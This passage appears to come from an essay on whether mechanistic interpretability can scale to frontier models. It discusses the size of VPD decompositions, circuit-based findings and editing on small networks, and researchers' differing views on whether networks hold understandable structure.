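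The results from VPD partly support the argument about size. Each component takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, so 10,000 components take between 15 and 38 million. The matrices they replace contain about 28 million. The decomposition may therefore be no shorter than the original, but its advantage is that only about 205 components matter at a time. That may be enough to investigate one prediction, just as programmers can fix a fault in software that none of them has read in full, but it isn't enough to rule out dangerous behaviour in cases nobody has examined.

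Results have improved since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote. Gao and colleagues used a circuit to find a mistake that dense models also make, and Bushnaq and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by editing one component. But both groups worked with small networks. A one-terabyte model that stores each weight in two bytes has 500 billion weights, about 7,500 times as many as the model decomposed with VPD.

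Researchers disagree about whether networks contain anything people can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it an assumption that networks reason in ways people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Goodfire considers its components growing evidence that weights are not too complex to understand, although it expects the method to need more work before it suits larger models.

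Gao and colleagues are less certain. They think that understanding a leading model across all its training text would take too many resources to be practical, and that capable models may do some tasks in ways that no simple description fits. They propose building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that might recur in larger ones. They also propose using bridges to connect a sparse model to a leading one, but only for a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than reading the whole network. Drori's results suggest that researchers would still have to test any circuit they found on prompts unlike the ones they used to find it.
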